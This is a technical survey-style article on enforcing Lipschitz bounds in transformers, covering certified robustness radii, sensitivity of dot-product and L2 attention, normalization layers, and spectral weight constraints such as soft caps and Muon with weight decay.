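# Enforcing Lipschitz bounds in transformers and language models

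## Lipschitz bounds and the parts of a transformer

A Lipschitz bound is a guaranteed limit on how much a function's output can change when its input changes. If a function has a bound of 3, moving the input by one unit in any direction, from any starting point, moves the output by at most three units. The name comes from the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down an early form of the inequality in an 1864 study of Fourier series (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). A neural network is a function, so it too may have a Lipschitz bound. The transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, has no bound in its standard form that holds for every possible input. Since about 2023, several groups have tried to build and train transformers that have one.

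Put exactly, a function f has Lipschitz bound K if, for every two allowed inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The smallest K that works is the function's Lipschitz constant. A function with a bound of 1 goes by the shorthand "1-Lipschitz"; the curve tanh(x) is an example, since its slope never exceeds 1. Plenty of ordinary functions have no bound at all. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give the exponential function, which gets steeper without limit as x grows, and the square root of |x|, which gets steeper without limit as x approaches zero.

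A function's Lipschitz bound depends on which inputs are allowed. The function x² has no bound over all real numbers, but between −3 and 3 its slope is between −6 and 6, so 6 is a bound there. Within 0.1 of x = 1, 2.2 is a bound. A bound that holds for all allowed inputs is called global. One that holds only near a given input is called local, and is usually smaller.

The Lipschitz constant is usually unknown for all but the smallest networks. Computing it exactly is NP-hard (no efficient method is known) even for simple fully connected networks, so researchers use upper bounds, which may be far above the true value. A small bound proves that a network is insensitive, but a large one may result from either a sensitive network or a crude calculation.

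### Matrices, chains and sums

Most of a network's computation is multiplying vectors by matrices. When a matrix W acts on two inputs, the difference between the outputs is W applied to the difference between the inputs. The Lipschitz constant of W is therefore the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This factor is called the spectral norm of W, and it equals W's largest singular value.

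The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) sends the vector (1, 1), of length 1.41, to (3, 9), of length 9.49, stretching it by a factor of 6.71. It sends (1, −1) to (3, −1), stretching it by a factor of only 2.24. The matrix stretches no vector by a larger factor than (1, 1), so its spectral norm is √45, or about 6.71, although none of its entries is larger than 5.

People who train transformers often prefer the RMS norm, which is the length of a vector divided by the square root of its dimension, so that a vector of ones has norm 1 whatever its dimension. The matching matrix norm, called RMS-to-RMS, is the spectral norm times the square root of the ratio of input to output dimension. A matrix with spectral norm 2 that maps vectors of 256 entries to vectors of 1,024 therefore has an RMS-to-RMS norm of 1. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025)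 uses these norms, and measures a whole text by the largest RMS norm of any token. The choice of norm matters when comparing published numbers. If every entry shifts by 0.01 in a text of 1,000 tokens with 768 entries each, the input moves by 0.01 in the paper's norm and by almost 9 in Euclidean norm.

Two rules give a bound for a whole network from the bounds of its parts. The first is that bounds multiply when functions are composed. If f has bound 2 and g has bound 3, then feeding the output of f into g gives a function with bound 6, because f at most doubles the difference between two inputs and g at most triples the result. The second is that bounds add when functions are added. The sum of f and g has bound 5, because in the worst case both outputs change in the same direction.

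The multiplication rule takes little compute but often overestimates the Lipschitz constant. Suppose one matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next matrix does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the rule gives a bound of 4, but applying both leaves every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the direction each layer stretches most lines up with that of the next. In a deep network, the overestimates from these mismatches multiply.

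Activation functions sit between the matrices and apply a simple curve to each entry. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists a constant of 1 for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smoother relative common in transformers. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a redesign of image transformers, treats GELU as 1-Lipschitz, and over a chain of twelve GELUs the discrepancy compounds to a factor of 4.3. Newhouse and colleagues divide GELU by its steepest slope, 1.1289, which brings its constant down to 1.

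### From a bound to a certificate

A classifier gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. A language model works the same way, with one score for every token it might produce next. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, and the top answer cannot change until that gap closes.

If the input moves by a distance d, the vector of scores moves by at most K · d. The gap closes fastest when the top score falls and its rival rises by the same amount. A shift of length s split evenly in this way moves each score by s/√2 and closes the gap by √2 · s. So the answer is safe as long as √2 · K · d stays below the margin, which gives, for Euclidean distance,

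certified radius = margin / (√2 · K).

Suppose three answers score 7, 4 and 1, and the network has a Lipschitz bound of 2. The margin is 3 and the certified radius is 3 / (2√2), or about 1.06, so no change to the input smaller than that can alter the top answer. With a bound of 200, the same scores certify a radius of only 0.0106. The radius doesn't show that the top answer is correct, because a confidently wrong answer also stays the same within it.

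Brau and colleagues illustrate the formula on a single small photograph. An ordinary image network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network's answer was certified to hold out to a distance of about 0.24. Solving the formula for the ResNet's Lipschitz constant gives a value of at least about 103, which is why its large margin did not protect it.

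A small Lipschitz bound K doesn't mean much without the margin. Dividing all of a network's scores by its bound K makes it 1-Lipschitz, an observation that Newhouse and colleagues credit to Louis Béthune and coauthors. The top answer stays the same, but the margin is also divided by K, so the certified radius does not change.

### The path through a transformer

A transformer language model first splits its text into **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly, so someone must define a distance before a Lipschitz bound can apply at this stage.

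The **embedding** table replaces each token with a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The table is a matrix with a finite Lipschitz bound, but most analyses start from the vectors it produces. They bound how much the network's output can change when those vectors change, but not how far changing a word moves the vectors.

The layers come next, and each has two blocks. The first, **attention**, updates each token's vector using information from the others. Three matrices turn every vector into a query, a key and a value. For each token, attention takes the dot product of its query with every key, uses the softmax function to turn the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Kim and colleagues proved that attention has no global Lipschitz bound, because the inputs affect the weights as well as the values, and attention's sensitivity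 can grow with the size of the inputs. It does have a finite bound when the inputs are limited in size.

That exception covers every language model in use, because a fixed vocabulary and a limited text length allow only finitely many inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) therefore treats the lack of a global bound as not a major limitation in practice. However, Kim and colleagues had already pointed out that proving a function has some bound doesn't establish the bound's size, and the proof is of little help if the true constant is enormous.

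The second block, the **MLP** (multilayer perceptron), handles each token's vector separately. One matrix widens the vector, an activation function acts on each entry, and a second matrix narrows it again. If the activation function has a finite Lipschitz constant, the MLP has a finite bound, which is the product of that constant and those of the two matrices. Squared ReLU, which some fast training recipes use, has no finite Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit, and Newhouse and colleagues replaced it with their rescaled GELU.

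Each block has a **residual connection**, which adds the block's input x to its output, giving x + block(x). This sum has a finite Lipschitz bound whenever the block does.

**Normalization layers** keep vectors at a steady scale, and most recent designs place one just before each block. The classic kind, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. When the entries are nearly equal, the divisor is close to zero, so a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Qi and colleagues show that LayerNorm in this form has no finite Lipschitz bound. Working versions add a small number ε inside the square root of the divisor, and Kim and colleagues proved that these have a finite bound that grows as 1/√ε. At the common setting of ε = 0.00001, that factor alone is about 316, and it enters the calculation at every normalization layer.

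After the last layer, a final matrix turns each vector into **logits**, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Like any matrix, it has a finite Lipschitz bound.

### Why residual connections double the bound

Even if every block, attention included, is 1-Lipschitz, the residual connections can make the network's overall bound large. By the addition rule, x + block(x) has a bound of 1 + 1 = 2. A block that copies its input reaches this bound, because the sum is then 2x and every difference doubles. The 145-million-parameter transformer of Newhouse and colleagues has 24 residual connections. If they were plain x + block(x) connections, the multiplication rule would give a bound of 2 to the 24th power, or 16,777,216.

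The true constant could be far lower. A block that returns −x is also 1-Lipschitz, but x + block(x) is then zero for every input, so its constant is 0. Qi and colleagues write the constant of a residual connection as exactly one plus that of the block, but this is only an upper bound. Weight norms alone cannot distinguish a block that copies its input from one that negates it, so a bound based only on those norms must use the larger figure.

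One remedy is to scale down each block's output. Qi and colleagues multiply it by a learned factor that starts at 0.1 or 0.2. With a factor of 0.1 and 1-Lipschitz blocks, the bound over 24 connections is 1.1 to the 24th power, a little under 10. Newhouse and colleagues, following Tim Large and coauthors, instead add 23/24 of the input to 1/24 of the block's output. If the block is 1-Lipschitz, so is this weighted average, and the bound stays at 1 at any depth. However, Newhouse and colleagues could not reach high accuracy while holding every block's Lipschitz constant to 1, and once the constants exceed 1, the bound grows with depth again.

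### Why anyone wants such a bound

Testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. In 2013 and 2014, two groups showed that perturbations too small for a person to notice can change a trained image classifier's output. Such perturbations rarely occur by chance, so ordinary test sets miss them, but an attacker can find them with little computation. According to Brau and colleagues, the defences that followed repeatedly withstood the known attacks and then failed against a better one. A Lipschitz bound covers all perturbations up to a given size, including those no one has thought of.

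Other methods also give guarantees, but they take more computation to run. Formal verification uses a solver to analyze the network, and the computation grows quickly with the number of neurons. Randomized smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability. With a known K, the certificate needs only one run of the model and one division. Transformers have so far gained little from this. Brau and colleagues know of none with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images, and they think Lipschitz transformers are better suited to stabilizing training.

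Qi and colleagues aimed for stable training, and they trained their image transformers without the usual slow ramp-up of the learning rate. Lipschitz bounds can also help with privacy. Differentially private training adds noise to hide the influence of any single example, and the designer can work out how much noise is enough from a bound on how the network responds to changes in its weights, rather than its inputs. A third use is low-precision arithmetic, which is easier when no number inside the network grows very large. On one batch of text, the largest internal value in a weight-limited model of Newhouse and colleagues was 160, against 148,480 in the unconstrained baseline, though they had not yet tested whether this helps. A loose bound does no harm for training or low precision, which depend on how the network behaves on real data, but a certificate needs K itself to be small.

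Every attempt to bound a transformer therefore raises the questions of how much accuracy the model loses and whether the bound is small enough to be informative. When Newhouse and colleagues held their 145-million-parameter model to a bound of 10, its top prediction was right for 21.2% of held-out tokens, against 39.4% for the baseline. The model matched the baseline once they loosened the limits on its weights, but the bound they could then prove was 10^264. Dividing any plausible margin by that number gives a certified radius of practically zero, so the bound is true but vacuous, meaning that it rules out nothing that could happen.

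## Mathematical results on how sensitive attention can be

Kim and colleagues proved that standard attention has no global Lipschitz bound, and their proof also shows which inputs make it steep. Later work established how steep attention can get when the inputs are limited in size.

### Why dot-product attention has no global bound

The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. The score for tokens i and j is then their product, and the output for token i is the softmax-weighted average of all the tokens.

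*Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/2. Attention can still be very sensitive because large tokens enter the calculation twice. When token i moves a little, its score with token j changes in proportion to the size of token j. The average then multiplies the resulting change in weight by token j again. Attention's slope can therefore grow with the square of the input size.

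Kim and colleagues made this exact by differentiating. The slope of output i with respect to token i contains the variance of the tokens, computed with the attention weights as probabilities. Large scores usually concentrate the weight on one token, which keeps this variance small. But if token i is zero, all its scores are zero too, and each of the N tokens gets a weight of 1/N however far apart they lie. The slope is then

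variance of the tokens + 1/N,

and the variance has no upper limit.

With the three tokens 0, 10 and −10, the first token's attention weights are a third each and its output is 0. If that token moves to 0.01, its scores with the other two become 0.1 and −0.1. The weight on 10 rises to 0.367, the weight on −10 falls to 0.301, and the output becomes 0.67, so it has moved 67 times as far as the input. With 100 and −100 in place of 10 and −10, the slope of the output at zero is 6,667.

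The output can't leave the range of the tokens, so the size of the jump is limited, but the shift that causes it can be arbitrarily small. With tokens 0, s and −s, a shift of 1/s puts two thirds of the weight on one side and moves the output by about 0.58 s, whatever the value of s.

The same argument works for tokens with many entries, for several attention heads and for every p-norm. Adding constant terms to the queries and keys does not make attention Lipschitz. When Kim and colleagues used an optimizer to search for inputs where attention has the steepest slope, the slope grew without levelling off. A 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still lists dot-product attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz.

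### Replacing dot products with distances

Kim and colleagues addressed this with **L2 attention**, which scores each pair of tokens by how close they are. The score is minus the squared distance between the query of token i and the key of token j, divided by the square root of the number of entries per head. A distant token could still shift the average a lot, but its weight shrinks exponentially with the square of its distance, which more than offsets the larger shift.

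For the tokens 0, s and −s, the slope of the first output with respect to the first token is:

| s | Dot-product attention | L2 attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.00 |

The slope of L2 attention in this arrangement peaks at about 1.65, when s is near 1.3.

Kim and colleagues proved that L2 attention, which is based on distances, can still have an unlimited slope if queries and keys come from different matrices. A token's query may then lie far from its own key and exactly halfway between two distant keys, so that a tiny shift moves the weight from one to the other. If the matrices are the same, each token's query is at distance zero from its own key, so the token always gives itself the largest weight. The design therefore uses one matrix for both queries and keys. It also multiplies each head's output by an extra matrix, which is required for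 the proof.

The bound for L2 attention is the product of the norms of the weight matrices and a factor that still grows with the number of tokens, N. When each token is a single number and the weights are 1, the bound is 4w + 1, where w solves w · exp(w + 1) = N − 1. This gives 11.5 for 100 tokens, 18.7 for 1,000 and 43 for a million, so the growth is roughly logarithmic. These bounds apply when the size of a change is measured by the largest change in any entry. In Euclidean distance, the bound has an extra factor of √N, which raises it to 115 for 100 tokens and 591 for 1,000.

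To test whether the logarithmic growth was just a product of the proof, Kim and colleagues searched for steep inputs at lengths from 100 to 1,000, starting from 50 random points each time. The steepest slopes they found grew at nearly the same rate as the bound but stayed below it, so the rate looks right, though the bound's constant factor may be too large.

If a block's Lipschitz constant is below 1, the sum x + block(x) is invertible, and a simple iteration recovers x from it. "The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention" tests this on 64 tokens, one of them set to zero. The iteration recovered the inputs when L2 attention was scaled down far enough, but it failed with dot-product attention. L2 attention lost little accuracy in the paper's small language experiment, which suggests that changing the score does little harm to performance. Cosine attention, which Qi and colleagues used for images,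 also removes the unbounded dot products.

A designer could also keep the dot product and limit the size of the inputs, but Kim and colleagues saw two difficulties with this. The Lipschitz bound would depend on the allowed input range, and deriving a useful bound would take substantial mathematical work. Each layer would also have its own range, which depends on the layers before it. Passing the inputs through a sigmoid would give all layers the same range, but gradients can vanish where the sigmoid is flat.

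### Bounds for inputs of limited size

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, did that mathematical work. Their main theorem covers a single attention head whose n input tokens all have Euclidean length at most R. Write V for the value matrix and A for the product of the key and query matrices, including the usual division by the square root of the head's dimension. The head's Lipschitz constant is then at most

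√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n),

where the double bars around a matrix stand for its spectral norm. For long tokens the bound grows as R²√n. If both norms are 1, then 100 tokens of length 1 give a bound of 39, and 100 tokens of length 10 give 3,468. Four times as many tokens double the bound.

The proof splits the derivative into the effects of changing the values, the keys and the query. The effect of the values shows where √n comes from. If all n tokens put their whole weight on one token, moving that token by one unit moves every output by one unit, and these n changes have a combined Euclidean length of √n. The keys contribute up to ‖A‖R²√n, because moving one token changes its score with all the others. A change in a query affects only one output, so it contributes ‖A‖R². The proof gives n + 1 where the theorem has 4n + 1. The theorem for masked attention, in which each token attends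 only to itself and earlier tokens, uses n + 1.

Part of the √n comes from the choice of norm. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) measures a text by its largest token, as Newhouse and colleagues do. In that norm, averaging with fixed weights never increases the difference between two texts, because n outputs that each move by one unit count as a change of one unit.

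No proof can remove the √n from the bound in Euclidean distance. Castin and colleagues constructed inputs with one token at one end of a line and all the others at the opposite end, placed so that nearly all the attention weight falls on the lone token. When V is the identity matrix, the slope at these inputs is at least √(n − 1)/2, provided n is at most 1 + exp(2γR²), where γ is computed from the eigenvalues of A. In pretrained BERT and GPT-2, two early transformer language models, γR² is between about 100 and 1,000. Even at 100, the condition holds for texts of up to 10^86 tokens.

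The R² factor is less typical. Castin and colleagues proved that if all tokens grow in proportion while their number stays fixed, the slope at almost every arrangement levels off at no more than ‖V‖√n. For example, if the tokens are 1, 100 and −100 instead of 0, 100 and −100, the first token's scores with the other two are 100 and −100. It puts practically all its weight on 100, so shifting it slightly has almost no effect on its output. The slope is steep only when the first token is very close to zero. Castin and colleagues warn that this limit oversimplifies trained models, whose tokens usually spread their weight over several others.

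A bound that grows with √n says nothing about texts of unlimited length. For these, Castin and colleagues treat a text as a distribution of tokens and measure how far the distribution moves. Building on calculations by Borjan Geshkovski and coauthors, they give a bound of

‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · exp(2‖A‖R²),

which doesn't contain n at all. The price is exponential growth in R². With both norms equal to 1, the bound is 30 at R = 1, about 39,000 at R = 2 and 1.8 billion at R = 3. At R = 3 it is smaller than the √n bound only for texts of more than about 3.5 × 10^15 tokens.

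This exponential growth does occur, but only with an extremely large number of tokens. When n is about exp(2γR²), Castin and colleagues found inputs where the slope of attention is roughly (γ/2) · R² · exp(γR²). Since exp(γR²) is then the square root of n, the slope still grows as R²√n. The inputs again consist of one lone token and a huge cluster, balanced so that each token in the cluster puts half its attention weight on the lone one.

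The length-free bound is therefore a poor basis for building a 1-Lipschitz attention layer. Castin and colleagues point out that dividing the layer's output by this bound would remove nearly all of the layer's effect on texts of ordinary length. They consider dividing by the √n bound promising where the number of tokens is fixed, as in image transformers.

Large Lipschitz bounds do less harm in some other uses. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* uses both results to limit how much a prompt can teach a fixed model. A function with a Lipschitz bound sends similar prompts to similar outputs, so prompts of a given length can produce only a limited number of distinguishable outputs. The paper proves that the number of input–output pairs a prompt can convey grows at most in proportion to its length, and that this number has a ceiling however long the prompt is. The limit for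 a given length depends on the Lipschitz bound only through a logarithm, so a large bound affects it less than it affects a certified radius, which is inversely proportional to the bound.

### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues also measured how sensitive attention is on ordinary text. They cut passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news stories into pieces of 2 to 100 tokens and recorded the vectors entering a chosen attention layer. At each input they estimated the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a very small change. For 100 tokens, the full matrix of derivatives would have 76,800 rows and as many columns, so they used an iterative method that estimates the constant without writing out the matrix.

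On real text, the Lipschitz constant of attention grew roughly as the fourth root of the sequence length in two versions of pretrained BERT, with and without masked attention, and in a GPT-2 with random weights. Going from 2 tokens to 100 multiplies the constant by 2.7 under fourth-root growth, compared with 7.1 under square-root growth.

Inputs modelled on the lone-token arrangement produced square-root growth. For BERT, the constructed tokens were about as long as real ones, with lengths of 15.5 and 21.5 in the two versions. For the random GPT-2, Castin and colleagues had to use tokens of length 100, compared with 27.7 on real text, because shorter ones gave slower growth. They built the inputs from the eigenvectors of A because gradient ascent, the usual way to search for bad inputs, had worked poorly.

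In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the Lipschitz constant could grow faster than the square root of the text length on real text. The theorem still holds, because it assumes a fixed bound R on token size, and the size of the tokens entering GPT-2's attention changed with text length. Castin and colleagues trace this change to GPT-2's learned position vectors. The fourth-root growth is therefore a pattern in some models on short texts, and it may not hold for the hundreds of thousands of tokens that current models accept.

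Typical texts are far from the worst case, and the gap between the two rates widens with length. This is somewhat reassuring for designers who want stable training. But a certificate cannot rely on the typical rate, because it must cover every point within its radius, and a measurement at one text covers only changes too small to alter the slope. The constructed inputs are vectors fed directly into one layer, and Castin and colleagues did not show that any actual text produces them. The worst case over real texts may therefore lie anywhere between the two measured rates.

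### What normalization layers add

Castin and colleagues' theorem requires a limit on token size, which normalization layers provide. RMSNorm, a simplified LayerNorm common in recent language models, divides each vector by its RMS norm and multiplies every entry by a learned gain. *Hista and Numca* proves that the output's Euclidean length is at most √d times the largest gain, where d is the dimension. The same limit holds for LayerNorm without its added offset. This explains the 27.7 measured in the random GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions and gains of 1, since √768 is about 27.7.

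This limit is large. With R² = 768 and both matrix norms equal to 1, the √n bound is about 26,600 for 100 tokens, and the bound that doesn't depend on sequence length is around 10^670. With RMSNorm, rewriting the layer so that its tokens have length 1 only moves the factor of 768 into the matrices. Newhouse and colleagues avoid this factor by dividing the dot products by the dimension instead of its square root.

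A function with bounded outputs can also have an unbounded slope. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) shows that LayerNorm in its pure form never produces an entry larger than √d before the gain, even though it has no Lipschitz bound. RMSNorm has no Lipschitz bound either. It maps (0.001, 0) to (1.41, 0) and (0, 0.001) to (0, 1.41), so inputs 0.0014 apart become outputs 2 apart, a stretch of 1,414. Inputs ten times closer to zero are stretched ten times more. Qi and colleagues report that the lack of a Lipschitz bound in a single LayerNorm could make training unstable unless the learning rate is ramped up slowly.

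The small constant ε in the divisor gives LayerNorm a finite bound, and *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) shows that it does the same for RMSNorm. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) gives RMSNorm's Lipschitz constant as g/√ε, where g is the gain. With g = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the stretch in the example falls from 1,414 to 309 and can never exceed 316.

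Far from zero, the slope is much smaller. *ModHiFi* (2025) uses the fact that dividing a vector by its length has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r when all inputs are at least a distance r from zero. To check this condition, it measures the smallest vectors entering each normalization layer over 100 samples of instruction data. These measurements support an estimate of typical behaviour but not a guarantee, because other text could produce a smaller vector.

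By the multiplication rule, RMSNorm followed by one attention head on 100 tokens has a bound of 316 × 26,600, or about 8.4 million. The two layers can be steepest at the same point. RMSNorm stretches most when a token is at zero, which is also where Kim and colleagues found that the slope of attention can be unlimited. Suppose A and V are identity matrices, one of the 100 tokens is zero, and the others are large and split evenly between two opposite directions. The variance is then about 760, and the slope of the combined block is about 316 × 760, or 240,000, so a tighter calculation could lower the bound by a factor of 35 at most.

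Pethick avoids this by choosing a much larger ε. If √ε is at least as large as the gain, RMSNorm doesn't increase the distance between any two inputs, and its output is still bounded. But the layer also normalizes less. With √ε and the gain both set to 1, a vector with an RMS norm of 0.01 comes out at about 0.01, whereas ordinary RMSNorm would bring it up to nearly 1.

Pethick also changes how attention computes its weights, using the Sinkhorn method to rescale the table of weights until its columns as well as its rows add up to 1. No token can then receive every token's full weight, which removes the cause of the √n. The resulting bound doesn't depend on the length of the text. It is the norm of the value matrix times the norm of the output matrix times 1 + 2B · exp(4B), where B reflects the size of the normalized inputs and of the query and key matrices. This last factor is 1.3 at B = 0.1,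 110 at B = 1 and about 11,900 at B = 2, so the bound is useful only if training keeps B small.

### Which functions a Lipschitz transformer can represent

All these redesigns restrict the network, which might rule out functions that a small Lipschitz bound would otherwise allow. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) proved in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* that one family of designs does not rule out such functions, at least when the network outputs a single number.

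The family treats one token x as the query and the rest of the text as its context. Its attention layer computes

x − η · (weighted average of Ay over the context tokens y),

where the weights come from softmax applied to the dot products of x and Ay. The same matrix A thus serves for both the scores and the values, and the average is subtracted instead of added. The MLP layer has a similar form, x − τ · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

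Each layer is a step of gradient descent on a convex function, one that curves upward everywhere. Unless the step is so long that it overshoots, it brings two points closer together or leaves their distance unchanged. In one dimension, the slope of the attention layer is 1 − η times the variance of Ay under the weights. This variance is unbounded in Kim and colleagues' proof, but here it is multiplied by η and subtracted from the 1 that the residual connection contributes. If η is at most 2 divided by the largest squared length of Ay, the slope stays between −1 and 1. For context tokens 0, 10 and −10, with A = 1 and the query at zero, the largest allowed η is 0.02 and the slope is 1 − 0.02 × 66.7, or −0.33. A stack of these layers is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the query at any depth, without the doubling that ordinary residual connections add to the bound.

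The theorem concerns functions that, on a limited range of inputs, are 1-Lipschitz in the query and C-Lipschitz in the context, for some chosen C. Networks built from these layers can approximate any such function to within any error tolerance across that range while obeying the same two limits. The result holds for any number of context tokens. The proof shows that the maximum and minimum of any two of these networks are also in the family, and that some network in the family matches any two target values that the Lipschitz limits strictly allow. By a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, these properties are enough to approximate all the target functions.

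The theorem shows only that a suitable network exists. It sets no limit on the number of layers or their width, so the network for a given tolerance could be far too large to build. It also does not show whether training would find the right weights, and Furuya and colleagues present the result as theory, not as a tested model. Training also has to enforce part of the bound separately, because the networks begin with a linear map into a larger space and end with a linear readout, and neither has a limit on its norm. The theorem selects only the networks whose overall constants are small enough.

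Furuya and colleagues name two further obstacles. The permitted η depends on the range of inputs reaching each layer, which is hard to estimate. The proof also covers only models that output a single number, while a language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the maximum-and-minimum argument doesn't work for vectors.

The theorem measures a change of context by the average distance the tokens move, so moving one token by one unit in a text of 1,000 tokens counts as a change of only 0.001. If a function's output moves by the same distance as that token, its context bound C must be at least 1,000, even though the theorem itself does not depend on the length of the text.

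## Ways to limit the size of weight matrices during training

The Lipschitz bound of an attention block or an MLP grows with the norms of its weight matrices. Training changes those matrices thousands of times, so a network that starts with a small bound keeps it only if some method limits the norms throughout training. Qi and colleagues limited the norms in their image transformers at the start of training but not afterwards.

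Brau and colleagues group the methods by where they apply the limit. The first group adds a penalty to the training loss. Training has to balance the penalty against the rest of the loss, so the weights come close to the limit but may exceed it. The second group uses a formula inside the network that turns free parameters into weights of limited norm. The weights then always obey the limit, but training has to evaluate the formula on every forward pass and differentiate through it on every backward pass. The third group builds the limit into the optimizer. Newhouse and colleagues take this approach, using a separate operation to shrink the weights after each optimizer step. They compared seven such operations.

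### Seven operations on singular values

A matrix rotates a vector, stretches or shrinks it along perpendicular axes, and rotates it again. The stretch factors are the matrix's singular values, and the largest is its spectral norm. Each of the seven methods changes the singular values without changing the axes. The table shows what the methods do to a matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2 when the limit is 1. The two decay methods shrink singular values by 10% per step.

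| Method | 3 becomes | 1 becomes | 0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, one step | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Spectral weight decay, one step | 2.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Projection towards orthogonal matrices | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spectral hammer | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Spectral soft cap | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Spectral hard cap | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

**Weight decay** is the oldest of these methods and a standard part of training. It multiplies the whole matrix by 1 − λη, where λ is the decay strength and η is the optimizer's step size. **Spectral weight decay** shrinks only the largest singular value. It sets no fixed limit on that value, which settles where the decay balances the growth from training updates.

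**Spectral normalization**, which Takeru Miyato and coauthors introduced for image-generating networks, divides the matrix by its spectral norm and multiplies it by the limit. This makes the spectral norm exactly equal to the limit, but one large singular value causes all the others to shrink by the same factor. In the example, 0.2 falls to 0.07 even though it was already within the limit.

**Projection towards orthogonal matrices** moves every singular value to 1, including the small ones. The matrix can then no longer give any input direction less weight than another, and Miyato and coauthors objected that this limits the information the singular values can carry. *Modular Manifolds*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses a variant of Muon that keeps the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training.

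Computing singular values directly is slow on the chips that train neural networks, so the projection uses a polynomial instead. The product WWᵀW has the same axes as W, with every singular value cubed. The matrix 1.5W − 0.5WWᵀW has singular values 1.5x − 0.5x³, and computing it takes only matrix multiplication. Repeating the step moves any singular value between 0 and 1 towards 1. A singular value of 3 would jump to −9 and diverge, so the method first scales the matrix down. Dividing by the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which is 3.17 here, reduces the singular value of 0.2 to 0.063, which then needs nine steps to reach 0.997. Brau and colleagues point out that gradient descent on an orthogonality penalty, with the right step size, is the same iteration. Newhouse and colleagues use a faster polynomial by Jiacheng You.

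**Spectral hammer** sets the largest singular value to the limit and leaves the others unchanged. It gives the ideal result in the table only because just one singular value exceeded the limit. With a limit of 1, it would change singular values of 3, 2 and 0.2 to 1, 2 and 0.2, and the norm would still be twice the limit.

**Spectral hard cap** lowers every singular value above the limit in one operation. For a limit of 1, it uses the identity

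min(1, x) = ½ · [1 + x − (1 − x) · sign(1 − x)],

with a polynomial in place of the sign function. The polynomial's error doesn't shrink as training slows down. Suppose it returned 0.99 where the sign is 1. A singular value of 0.2 would come out as 0.204, and after 100 applications it would have drifted to 0.52, even if the optimizer had stopped moving. Newhouse and colleagues warn that errors of this kind can build up late in training, when the step size falls towards zero.

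They address this problem with **spectral soft cap**, which replaces each singular value x with y = x − αx³ and then replaces y with y + αy³, where α sets the strength. For small values the two operations nearly cancel, so x falls by only about 3α²x⁵. Halving a singular value makes this reduction 32 times smaller, which is why 0.2 hardly changes in the table.

The table uses α = 0.0764, which maps a singular value of 3 to 1. The same α would map 2 to 1.59, so the soft cap is not a general way to clip a matrix. It works well for trimming a small overshoot after each training step if the size of the overshoot is known in advance.

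### Muon's update and the 1/λ limit

The optimizer Muon, which Keller Jordan and coauthors introduced in 2024, takes steps of known size. *The Polar Express* (Amsel, Persson and colleagues, 2025) describes its update. Muon keeps a running average of recent gradients, replaces this average with the nearest matrix whose singular values are all 1, and subtracts η times the result from the weights. If the averaged gradient has singular values 3, 1 and 0.2, the step's singular values are all η. The replacement is the same projection as in the table, but Muon applies it to the step instead of the weights.

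The step has spectral norm η regardless of the gradient's size. By the triangle inequality, one step can therefore raise the spectral norm of the weights by at most η. Newhouse and colleagues rescale the step so that its RMS-to-RMS norm is η, and their limits apply to that norm.

Weight decay then acts as a strict limit. If the weights have norm w, decay lowers it to w(1 − λη), and the step adds no more than η. The norm can't grow any further once

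w = w(1 − λη) + η,

which gives w = 1/λ. The step size drops out of the result. A decay strength of 0.1 limits the norm to 10, and a decay strength of 1 limits it to 1.

*Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs* (Pethick, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to enforce the same limit. At each step, the new weights are a weighted average of the old weights and a matrix of norm 1/λ. If the old weights have norm at most 1/λ, so does the average, so weights that start within the limit stay within it.

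*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves that when a weight matrix's norm starts above 1/λ, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − λη, where η is the step size. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, a norm of 3 is at most 2.8 after one step and 1.01 after fifty. If the step size falls quickly, training may end before the excess is gone. When the values of λη sum to 1 over the whole run, about 37% of the initial excess can remain.

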